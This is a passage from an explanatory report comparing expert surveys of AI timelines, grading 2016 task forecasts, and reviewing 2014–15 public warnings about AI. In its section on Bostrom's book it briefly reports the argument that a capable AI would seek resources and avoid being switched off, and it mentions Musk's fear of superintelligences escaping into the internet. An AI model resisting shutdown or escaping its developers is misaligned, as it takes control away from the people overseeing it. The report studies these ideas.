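| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| | General AI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| | Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | Same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
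| | 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| | All four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 of 193 (41%) | Superintelligence | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | Not reported |
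| Walsh, 2017 | AI conference authors | 200 (rate not reported) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| | Robotics experts | 101 (rate not reported) | Same | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| | Readers of The Conversation | 548 (open invitation) | Same | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 164 complete of 406 (40%) | One broad system doing 99% of paid tasks | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |
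| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors | 524 of 2,652 (20%), 296 analysed | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |

Walsh's 90% dates for experts are less precise than they look, because his respondents chose from a list of dates that ended at 2100, followed only by "after 2100" and "never". The 2061 date is also an estimate, between the listed dates of 2050 and 2075.

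### From three answers to one curve

Müller and Bostrom took the median answer to each question, while Grace and colleagues built a probability curve for each respondent and averaged the curves.

Each person had supplied three points. Some gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. A computer then searched for the gamma curve that passed closest to the three points. Gamma curves start at zero today, rise, and level off towards 100%. Two numbers fix each curve, a "shape" and a "scale" θ, measured in years. When the shape is 2, the chance of arrival within t years is

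F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)·e^(−t/θ).

Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance at 15 years, 50% at 40 and 90% at 100. With θ = 24, the formula gives 13%, 50% and 92%. To fit the formula by least squares, the computer squares the three gaps and adds them up, here 0.0009 + 0 + 0.0004 = 0.0013, and tries other shapes and scales until it can't make the total any smaller.

To get the group's forecast, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. The average reached 50% after 45 years.

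Averaging gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the early dates. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 28%, 1% and 1%, the average is 10%, even though two of the three think it very unlikely. In the real survey, likewise, the averaged curve reached 10% after nine years, but the median answer from respondents asked directly when the chance would reach 10% was 15 years.

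Zhang and colleagues later combined the 2016 answers differently, drawing a single curve from the median shape and median scale across all respondents. This gives 2032, 2058 and 2106 for the three dates. The change of method alone moves the 50% date by three years and the 10% date by seven. Both methods also force every respondent's curve to reach 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so neither can represent a person who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

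### How wording moved the dates

In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%, rather than the 50% expected if the wording made no difference. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by the research project that ran the survey, explains that the second question was meant to say 50 years and that "40" was a typing error. The error happened to make the two answers directly comparable.

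People asked for probabilities gave medians of 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 36.5 years comes close to these answers, with 3%, 11% and 30%, and reaches 50% after about 61 years. Asking for a probability instead of a date therefore moved the 50% point roughly two decades later.

AI Impacts found that asking for dates also produced earlier forecasts for most of the narrower tasks and occupations in the survey, and among online workers who had answered the questions earlier. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They report that asking for dates made timelines 57% shorter, but they seem to have read the coefficient of −0.57 as a percentage. Because their model predicts the logarithm of the number of years, the coefficient means timelines were about 43% shorter (e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57). Nobody knows which wording gives more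 accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight.

Describing the event differently had a much larger effect. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Labor would be fully automatable when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged curve for this event reached a 10% probability after 20 years and 50% after 122, compared with 9 and 45 years for HLMI.

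These answers cannot all be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive no earlier than full automation, yet respondents put it 77 years earlier. The median answers conflict in the same way. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years but a 0.01% chance of full automation in the same period. They also expected HLMI in 40 years but the automation of their own job, AI researcher, in 50.

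Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The people in the occupations group had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when considering "every task". They may also have pictured the job they thought hardest to automate, or considered what employers would allow instead of what machines could do. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

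The 2016 researchers' date of 2061 for human-level AI is therefore incomplete without the 2138 date that the same population gave when the question was about jobs. The order of the questions may have affected Walsh's results too. Before answering the HLMI question, his respondents classified 70 occupations as either at risk of automation or not, which could help explain why his experts gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's. It can't explain the gap between his experts and the news readers, because both groups classified the same occupations.

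AI Impacts also tried Robin Hanson's method of asking researchers how far their own subfield has come towards human-level ability since they joined it, then assuming that progress continues at that pace. If someone has worked for ten years and thinks the subfield has covered a fifth of the distance, the estimate is another forty years. Hanson had found that this gave much longer timelines than asking for a date directly. Respondents don't have to imagine general AI, but the method fails if progress speeds up, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

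### Asia and North America

Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts differed widely by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

Where respondents earned their first degree is only a proxy for where they come from, and many of those educated in Asia were working elsewhere. The gap also varied by question. The two groups' forecasts for full automation of labor were 104 and 169 years, but their forecasts for truck driving were within half a year of each other. The groups seem to have disagreed more about long-term progress than about what machines would do soon.

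In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again found that researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates, though they warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped people by where they lived instead. In all five of their scenarios, residents of Asia gave later estimates than residents of North America, although they did not test that difference directly. The gap may therefore reflect where people grew up or studied, rather than whether they work in Asia or North America.

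The surveys do not explain this gap, but it means that any average forecast depends on who is in the sample. If a conference draws more authors who studied in China, its average forecast can become years earlier even if no one changes their mind.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, like Walsh, distrusted the 2012–13 survey and its mixture of groups. He asked the AAAI Fellows one multiple-choice question about when they thought "we" would achieve superintelligence. The 80 who replied included Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. According to Walsh, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

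Etzioni combined the last two groups and argued that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article, "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", appeared in MIT Technology Review in September 2016.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. Dafoe, a political scientist, was a co-author of the 2016 survey, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had warned about the risks of advanced AI. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone may expect it in forty years and still want to prepare now. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years".

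Dafoe and Russell were right on this point. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence should come later, so a Fellow who agreed with them exactly would have chosen the answer that Etzioni counted as reassurance. The 25% who chose "never" are better evidence for his side, although their answers could reflect either firm disbelief or mild doubt, because the poll did not record probabilities.

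Grace and colleagues had asked researchers directly about the danger a few months before the exchange. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. After reading an excerpt from Russell's argument, 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it was less valuable at that time than working on other problems in the field. The title of Etzioni's article misdescribes these researchers, but most of them shared his view that the matter was not urgent.

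### Did expectations shorten between 2012 and 2019?

None of the available comparisons clearly shows that the forecast dates for human-level AI moved closer between the earliest and the latest of these surveys, although AlexNet, AlphaGo and the first large language models all appeared in that period.

Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, the most-cited authors gave 2050 in 2013, and Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 in 2017. The forecast wait grew from 37 to 44 years, but the surveys differed in their respondents, the order of the questions and the form of the answers.

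The 2016 and 2019 surveys are a better match because both drew on authors from the same two conferences. When Zhang and colleagues combined the answers to both in the same way, the 50% date was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey, or 42 and 41 years away. The milestone was easier in 2019, and the share of respondents with a first degree from Asia, among those whose background is known, had risen from about a third to 39%. Each change by itself should have produced an earlier date, so the stable dates could hide a small move towards longer timelines.

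Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. This is the only comparison that keeps both the people and the definition the same, but the sample is small and the shift is not statistically significant. Nearly all of the shift came from the 22 people who gave probabilities, whose median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who gave dates, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 to 40 years, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059.

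The same researchers were becoming more optimistic about narrower goals. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts for 13 of 18 single tasks had moved earlier since 2016. They found no significant correlation between a respondent's dates for these tasks and that respondent's date for human-level AI. Many respondents seem not to have based their forecast for human-level AI on their forecasts for single tasks. That would explain how researchers could see programs improve faster than expected for seven years and still place human-level AI about four decades away.

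### The editions of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey three times after GPT-3 with the 2016 definitions of HLMI and full automation. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey, almost the same as in 2016. In the 2023 survey, held about a year later, it was 2047, 13 years sooner. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The timing suggests that chatbots changed researchers' forecasts when image recognition and Go had not, though neither survey tested why the forecasts changed.

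The forecast for full automation of labor also moved, from 2164 to 2116, but the answers to the two questions still conflicted. In 2023 researchers expected machines that can do every task 69 years before machines that can do every job, compared with 77 years in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys, along with the risk that samples overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

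AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates that the forecast dates moved earlier again. By the time it was published, several of the old 10% dates had passed, including 2022 for Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole and 2025 for the 2016 survey. No machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but an event given a 10% chance of happening by a certain date usually hasn't happened by then. The 50% dates from the same two surveys, 2040 and 2061, are still 14 and 35 years away.

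## How researchers' 2016 forecasts for single tasks turned out

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach human level and when it would manage each of 32 single tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for human-level AI, but many of the task forecasts can be checked, which helps test whether researchers can foresee progress in their own field. So far, the forecast dates have been a few years too late for several language tasks, decades too late for competition mathematics, and too early for laundry and some games.

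### Two sets of medians

Respondents had to say when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. According to AI Impacts, each person saw four tasks picked at random, so only 24 to 52 of the 352 researchers in the survey considered each task.

As with human-level AI, asking for dates produced earlier forecasts than asking for probabilities. Grace (2017) found that the median respondent thought 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years among people who gave dates, but only 16 among those who gave probabilities. One task was to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The median among people who gave dates was a 50% chance within seven years, or by 2023, while the median among those who gave probabilities didn't reach 50% until 20 years, or 2036.

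As a result, two sets of medians are in use. The paper's figures come from averaged curves that combine both groups. Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (in *Through a Glass Darkly*) each graded the forecasts in 2023, using the plain medians of the people who gave dates. The two sets differ by less than three years for most of the tasks below, but by nine years for Go.

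The table follows the order of the paper's figures because those figures draw on everyone who answered. The third column gives the medians the two graders used. "Not by 2023" means that both Levermore, in February, and Alexander, in June, judged that nobody had yet done the task.

| Task | 50% point in the paper, in years | Median of people who gave dates | Outcome | Compared with the paper's date |
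|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 (2019) | 4 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 (2020) | 3 | 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.6 (2022) | 5.5 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 6 (2022) | 5 | Not by 2023; disputed | Late |
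| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 (2024) | 10 | 2022; disputed | Two years early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 (2024) | 7 | Not by 2023 | Unsettled |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 8.2 (2024) | 10 | 2021; disputed | Three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay | 9.6 (2026) | 7 | 2023; disputed at the time | Three years early |
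| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 17.6 (2034) | 8.5 | Not by 2023 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 (2050) | 35 | December 2025; perfect scores are company-reported | 24 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 (2059) | 50 | Partly, by June 2026; disputed | Not yet due |

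Developments since 2023 do not change the verdicts of "late." Laundry folding, for example, missed its forecast date even if robots have since mastered it.

Several verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task. The StarCraft task was to beat the best human players. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players but could not reliably beat the champions. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals the same year, including a former World Series of Poker champion, but it did not play in that tournament. For the Python task, the system was supposed to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. A strict grader could object that a model trained on public code has had thousands of sorting programs in its training data.

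Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet write the essay, and Alexander judged in June that it could. In between, OpenAI released GPT-4, which wrote much better than its predecessors.

Angry Birds is the most obvious miss, since respondents had rated it the easiest task of all. But it is weak evidence about what was feasible in the survey's sense. A leading laboratory might well have succeeded if it had put a team on the game for a year, but the large laboratories were working on other things. Both graders could only check what somebody had publicly done, which makes AI progress look slower than it would under the survey's definition.

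### How the forecasts looked in 2023

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023 and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the task was done and 0 if it wasn't. Perfect foresight gives a score of 0, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

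By Levermore's method, the researchers had given poker a 90% chance of being done by then, seven other tasks 50%, and the other 24 tasks 10%. Poker adds 0.01 to the total, and the seven tasks add 0.25 each. Of the 24 tasks given 10%, six had been done, which add 0.81 each, and 18 had not, which add 0.01 each. The total is 6.8. Dividing that by the 32 tasks gives Levermore's score of 0.21.

Levermore found that the researchers' score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times as fast (0.29). They showed no general bias towards early or late dates, and he concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

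The score is less impressive beside the 0.22 that a person would have got by giving every task the same 9 in 32 chance. If the essay task were also counted as done, that one change would raise the researchers' score to 0.24. However, Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which made their score somewhat worse than it should have been. If a task had a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten, he treated it as 10% throughout the years between.

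Alexander was at first more enthusiastic. He counted six tasks that had come early and six that had come late, and marvelled that in 2016 the experts had forecast the high-school essay for 2023, exactly the year he judged it done. His count was roughly right, since the dates in his table give six early and eight late if near misses count as misses. The essay forecast seems less impressive than he thought. He credited it to a panel of 352 experts, but only 42 people answered that question, and the 2023 date comes from only some of them. The paper's combined forecast for the essay is 2026.

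### The same questions in 2022

His opinion changed when he looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts asked a mostly different group of researchers about the same 32 tasks. By June 2023, nine of the tasks had been achieved, all earlier than the respondents expected. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. They expected AI to reach World Series level at poker in 2027, although Pluribus had already done so in 2019.

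Respondents may have assumed that they would not be asked about something AI had already done, and concluded that the task must be harder than it sounded. Alexander checked this with five tasks that, by his account, ChatGPT was the first to achieve. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, so these tasks had not yet been done when the researchers answered. The researchers' median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years.

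To explain the contrast between the surveys, Alexander suggested that people predict a number of years rather than a date. Someone who finds a problem hard but not hopeless might say "seven years" whenever they are asked. If AI then solved the problem in 2023, that answer would have been exactly right in 2016 but six years too late in 2022. Alexander compared the two sets of forecasts and found that the median task's predicted date had moved three years later over six years. Respondents were halfway between sticking to a date and always giving the same number of years.

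The 2016 answers also support this. Among the people who gave dates, the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. These included transcribing speech, assembling any Lego set, beating the fastest runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, and writing a top-40 song. Careful study of such different problems seems unlikely to lead to the same round number so often.

However, the score of nine early and none late exaggerates how much worse the 2022 group did. The nearest date in Alexander's table for the 2022 survey is 2024, so any task achieved by June 2023 had to count as early, and none could yet count as late. The stronger evidence against the 2022 group is that they gave such low probabilities to things that were months away or already done.

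Alexander also set aside as outliers three tasks that the 2022 respondents expected much sooner than the 2016 group had. Two of them were in mathematics. The 2022 respondents expected machines to match the best Putnam entrants by 2027, 24 years earlier than the 2016 group had, and to produce publishable theorems by 2037, 29 years earlier. In mathematics, at least, researchers had revised their forecasts rather than predicting the same number of years ahead as before, and their new Putnam date was off by less than two years.

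### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The Putnam is a six-hour exam for undergraduates in North America, with 12 problems and a maximum of 120 points. In December 2025, 4,335 students took it, and their median score was 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The highest score was 110.

The strongest evidence that AI has reached this level comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), for which a team at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT had the contest's official jury grade AI answers. The best entry, from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 86%, or about 103 points, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The jury knew that the answers came from an AI.

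Two companies report perfect scores. Axiom, a start-up, says in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that its program solved eight problems within the exam time and the other four later. The program writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom published the proofs, so outsiders can verify them but not the timing. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the first problem took 110 minutes, and its proof is 652 lines long. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, so Axiom's program did not match the best student within the time limit.

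*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues at Google, 2026) also reports Lean proofs of all 12 problems. The system runs Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop. The model drafts a proof, the Lean checker returns the errors, and the model revises. If that fails, the model splits the theorem into smaller statements and works on each separately, keeping whatever it has already proved. Without the loop, when it had to write each proof in one go, the same model solved none of the 12, even with 128 attempts per problem.

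A strict grader might still require an AI to score more than 110 points within six hours. But the remaining gap is a few points, and in 2016 researchers had forecast a 50% chance of success by 2050.

The theorem task is much harder to settle because it has several parts. The machine must come up with theorems that top journals would publish and prove them routinely, without help. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of a set of questions taken from recent research papers. Those questions ask for a final answer, such as a number or a formula, not a proof. The paper did not test whether models can propose good conjectures. Kung and colleagues went further and used LEAP to prove nine research problems of the kind posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but people had already chosen and stated the problems.

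Reliability is another obstacle, because a journal could not accept work from an author who often claims to prove false statements. The ETH team altered statements from real papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 claimed a proof 28% of the time, and the next-best model did so 62% of the time.

Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (June 2026) that the best system scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems new to the systems, and fell short of top mathematicians. According to Scientific American, some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still gave a wrong answer, and many of the papers lacked proper citations. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post (2026) that it is a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. Her objection applies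 to the survey task, which includes finding the theorems.

These results will probably be out of date soon. The best model available before the 2025 USA Math Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam. Even if machines take another ten years to find and prove theorems routinely, that will be more than two decades earlier than forecast in 2016.

### Whether the researchers ranked the tasks correctly

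The forecasts did only slightly better than chance. In Levermore's grading, four of the eight tasks that researchers had thought at least 50% likely were done by February 2023, compared with six of the other 24. Alexander calculated a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected tasks to be achieved and the actual order. The 2016 ranking looks worse after AI's later progress in mathematics, because respondents had put the Putnam second from last among the 32 tasks, ahead of only the theorem task.

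Levermore noticed in 2023 that text and coding were progressing faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The Putnam results show that mathematics also progressed faster than expected. The evidence that physical tasks came later than forecast is weaker than people often suggest, because it comes from laundry alone. The survey had only two other robot tasks, the Lego set and the five-kilometre race, and the forecast dates for both were still in the future when Levermore and Alexander graded the survey.

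The language tasks that arrived early, including essays, code and open-ended questions, all became feasible because companies trained large models on enormous amounts of text. The researchers of 2016 judged each task separately and missed this one development, which made many of them easier at once. Mathematics then benefited from the same models. It also helps that a program like Lean can check a proof instantly, while robots folding clothes have no comparable check.

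The survey defined human-level AI as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to prove publishable theorems only about two years before that point, so they apparently thought research mathematics would be one of the last tasks to be automated. Early success in mathematics shows that they were wrong about which tasks would take longest. It brings the date of human-level AI forward only as far as it also speeds up the slowest tasks, so that forecast should not automatically move by as much as the Putnam date.

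## Public warnings from Musk, Hawking, Gates and Wozniak, 2014 and 2015

In 2014 and 2015, newspaper readers were much more likely to hear about advanced AI from four famous men who did not work on it than from surveys of researchers. The four were the physicist Stephen Hawking, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Only Musk named a date within ten years, and it was for a danger he did not describe as human-level AI, though people often remember the four men's warnings as predictions that human-level AI was close.

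| Date | Speaker and occasion | What he expected | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Hawking, article with three other scientists | AI could be the best or worst event in history | None |
| October 2014 | Musk, event at MIT | AI is probably the biggest threat to human existence | None |
| November 2014 | Musk, comment on the website Edge | "Something seriously dangerous" | Five years, ten at most |
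| December 2014 | Hawking, BBC interview | "Full" AI could end the human race | None |
| January 2015 | Gates, questions on Reddit | Machines do many jobs, then become intelligent enough to worry about | "A few decades" between the two |
| March 2015 | Wozniak, newspaper interview | Computers take over from people | None |
| May 2015 | Hawking, conference in London | Computers overtake people | Within 100 years |
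| October 2015 | Hawking, questions on Reddit | Human-level AI | Nobody knows |

### Warnings without a date

Hawking wrote the Independent's *Stephen Hawking* with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, though the headline names only him. They argued that no physical law prevents a machine from computing better than a brain, and that a machine smarter than people could keep improving its own design. They gave no date, but compared the situation to aliens sending word that they would arrive in a few decades, when people would not simply wait for them. That is a reason to prepare even if nobody knows the date. The four listed self-driving cars, the program that won the quiz show Jeopardy! and assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress, though all of these are narrow AI.

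Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October 2014, answering an audience question at MIT, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's transcription, he said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He added that "we're summoning the demon" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, Kedmey (2014) described this as a warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had called it a guess.

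That December, Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking*. He thought such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, would fall behind. City A.M. also reported that a program had passed the Turing test in June by fooling 30% of human judges. But the program had posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in a foreign language, which excused its odd answers, so the result was poor evidence that full AI was near.

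Wozniak gave no date either, though some reports attributed one to him. He told the Australian Financial Review in March 2015 that computers would take over from humans, "no question". In the passage that the blog Afflictor copied from the interview, the phrase "within the next 30 years" is part of the reporter's summary of predictions by writers like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which Wozniak said he used to dismiss. Trusted Reviews' *Apple’s Steve Wozniak* presented this as Wozniak's own suggestion that AI could surpass people in 30 years.

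Quartz reported that Wozniak also thought the takeover might slow down or stop if chips stopped doubling in power about every two years, the trend known as Moore's Law. He later dropped his concern, partly because he decided Moore's Law would not make machines think as people do, according to Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*. But in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of large language models (Fortune, 2023).

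### Bostrom's book and Musk's view of DeepMind

Much of the content of these warnings also appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine better than people at designing AI might improve itself very quickly. He also argued that intelligence would not guarantee good goals, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He concluded that people would need to work out how to control such a machine before building it. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in early August, in the same post in which he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

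Hawking's first warning appeared two months before Bostrom's book, so the book cannot explain it. But Hawking and his co-authors had already listed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute among the few groups working seriously on the problem. Like Bostrom, they took the idea of self-improving machines from I. J. Good's 1965 work.

The dates in *Superintelligence* came mainly from the survey that Bostrom had run with Müller. Bostrom thought that the respondents put too little probability on late arrival. He concluded only that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and might come much sooner or much later. He observed that forecasters of radical change like to place it about twenty years ahead, which is near enough to matter but far enough away to be safe for the forecaster. He was more definite about what might follow human-level AI than about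 when it would come.

Musk attributed his much shorter estimate to his contact with DeepMind. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says the pace of progress is 'close to exponential'* identifies him as an early investor in the company. He told the television channel CNBC that June that he did not invest in AI firms for the return. Manchester University's *Worries Musk* quotes him as saying he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". DeepMind's main public result by then was a program that had learned to play Atari video games. AlphaGo was more than a year away, so outsiders could not check whatever Musk had seen or heard.

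Gates and Wozniak added famous names to the argument but little evidence. Gates wrote that he agreed with Musk, and Wozniak told his interviewer that he agreed with Hawking and Musk, according to VentureBeat. The four warnings therefore support the concern much less than they would if each man had reached it independently.

### Musk's five to ten years

In mid-November 2014, a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge under "The Myth of AI", an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written it, but as a private email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. In every copy, the central sentence reads, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe." Musk then added "10 years at most", which the IBTimes headline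 left out.

The copies also differ in wording. In the IBTimes version, Musk describes the pace of progress in "artificial intelligence", while SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence". The meaning is nearly the same, because in both he goes on to say that he does not mean narrow AI. The forum post *Musk on AGI Timeframes* has a fuller text that includes an example of the danger. In it, Musk wrote that the leading companies believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet.

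The forecast's deadline was November 2019, or November 2024 on the longer limit. For it to come true as most readers understood it, an AI system with fairly general abilities had to cause serious harm by then, or escape from its developers and threaten to. The system did not have to match people at every task. Accidents with single-purpose systems don't count, since Musk had excluded narrow AI. He still insisted on the distinction in March 2018, when he accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of confusing narrow and general AI. Morris (2018) covered the exchange in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*. Two weeks after the exchange, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but that accident doesn't count because a driving program is narrow AI.

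By November 2019 the most general AI systems known to the public were text programs like GPT-2, and none had caused a disaster. By November 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using far more capable chatbots. Criminals used them for fraud, among other things, but no AI had escaped control in the way Musk described or caused harm on that scale. On these terms the forecast was wrong at both dates, and anything AI systems have done since November 2024 falls outside the period it covered.

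Musk's warning could be read more charitably as claiming only that AI would have a real chance of causing a catastrophe by 2024. Many researchers in 2023 thought catastrophe was a serious possibility, though fewer thought that the models of the day could cause it, and others rejected the idea altogether. But Musk deserves little credit for this weaker claim. It was nearly impossible to refute, and it was not very bold, since Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022.

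His missed date doesn't show that people who were equally sure of the opposite were right. The writer Byron Reese, for example, quoted the comment in Entrepreneur and replied that he believed the human-like AI of films was "a century or more away", but ten years without a disaster is not evidence that such AI will take a hundred years.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

Musk and DeepMind's three founders attended a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found the year before. The institute's list of participants, *The Future of AI* (2015), also includes Stuart Armstrong from Bostrom's institute. The organisers invited no journalists and let nobody pass on another person's statements without permission, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) explains. Most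 of what the participants told one another about when human-level AI would arrive is therefore unknown, although many speakers later posted their talks.

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 to find research that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls" (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). An open letter with the same aim followed within days, and Musk then gave $10 million for such research.

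The letter gave no date for human-level AI. Its signatories agreed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would probably grow, and they called for work on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. An attached list of research priorities made only one cautious argument about timing, which was that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of building machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Few would confidently call that chance negligible, it argued, given how badly experts had misjudged other technologies. One example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

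That wording allowed people with very different timelines to sign. Hawking, Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun all did, so a signature doesn't show that someone expected human-level AI soon. CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) later described the letter as a warning against uncontrolled AI development, which is closer to Musk's speeches than to the letter itself. Andrew Ng and other leading researchers soon publicly objected to the more alarming version of the warning.

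### Gates and Hawking on decades and centuries

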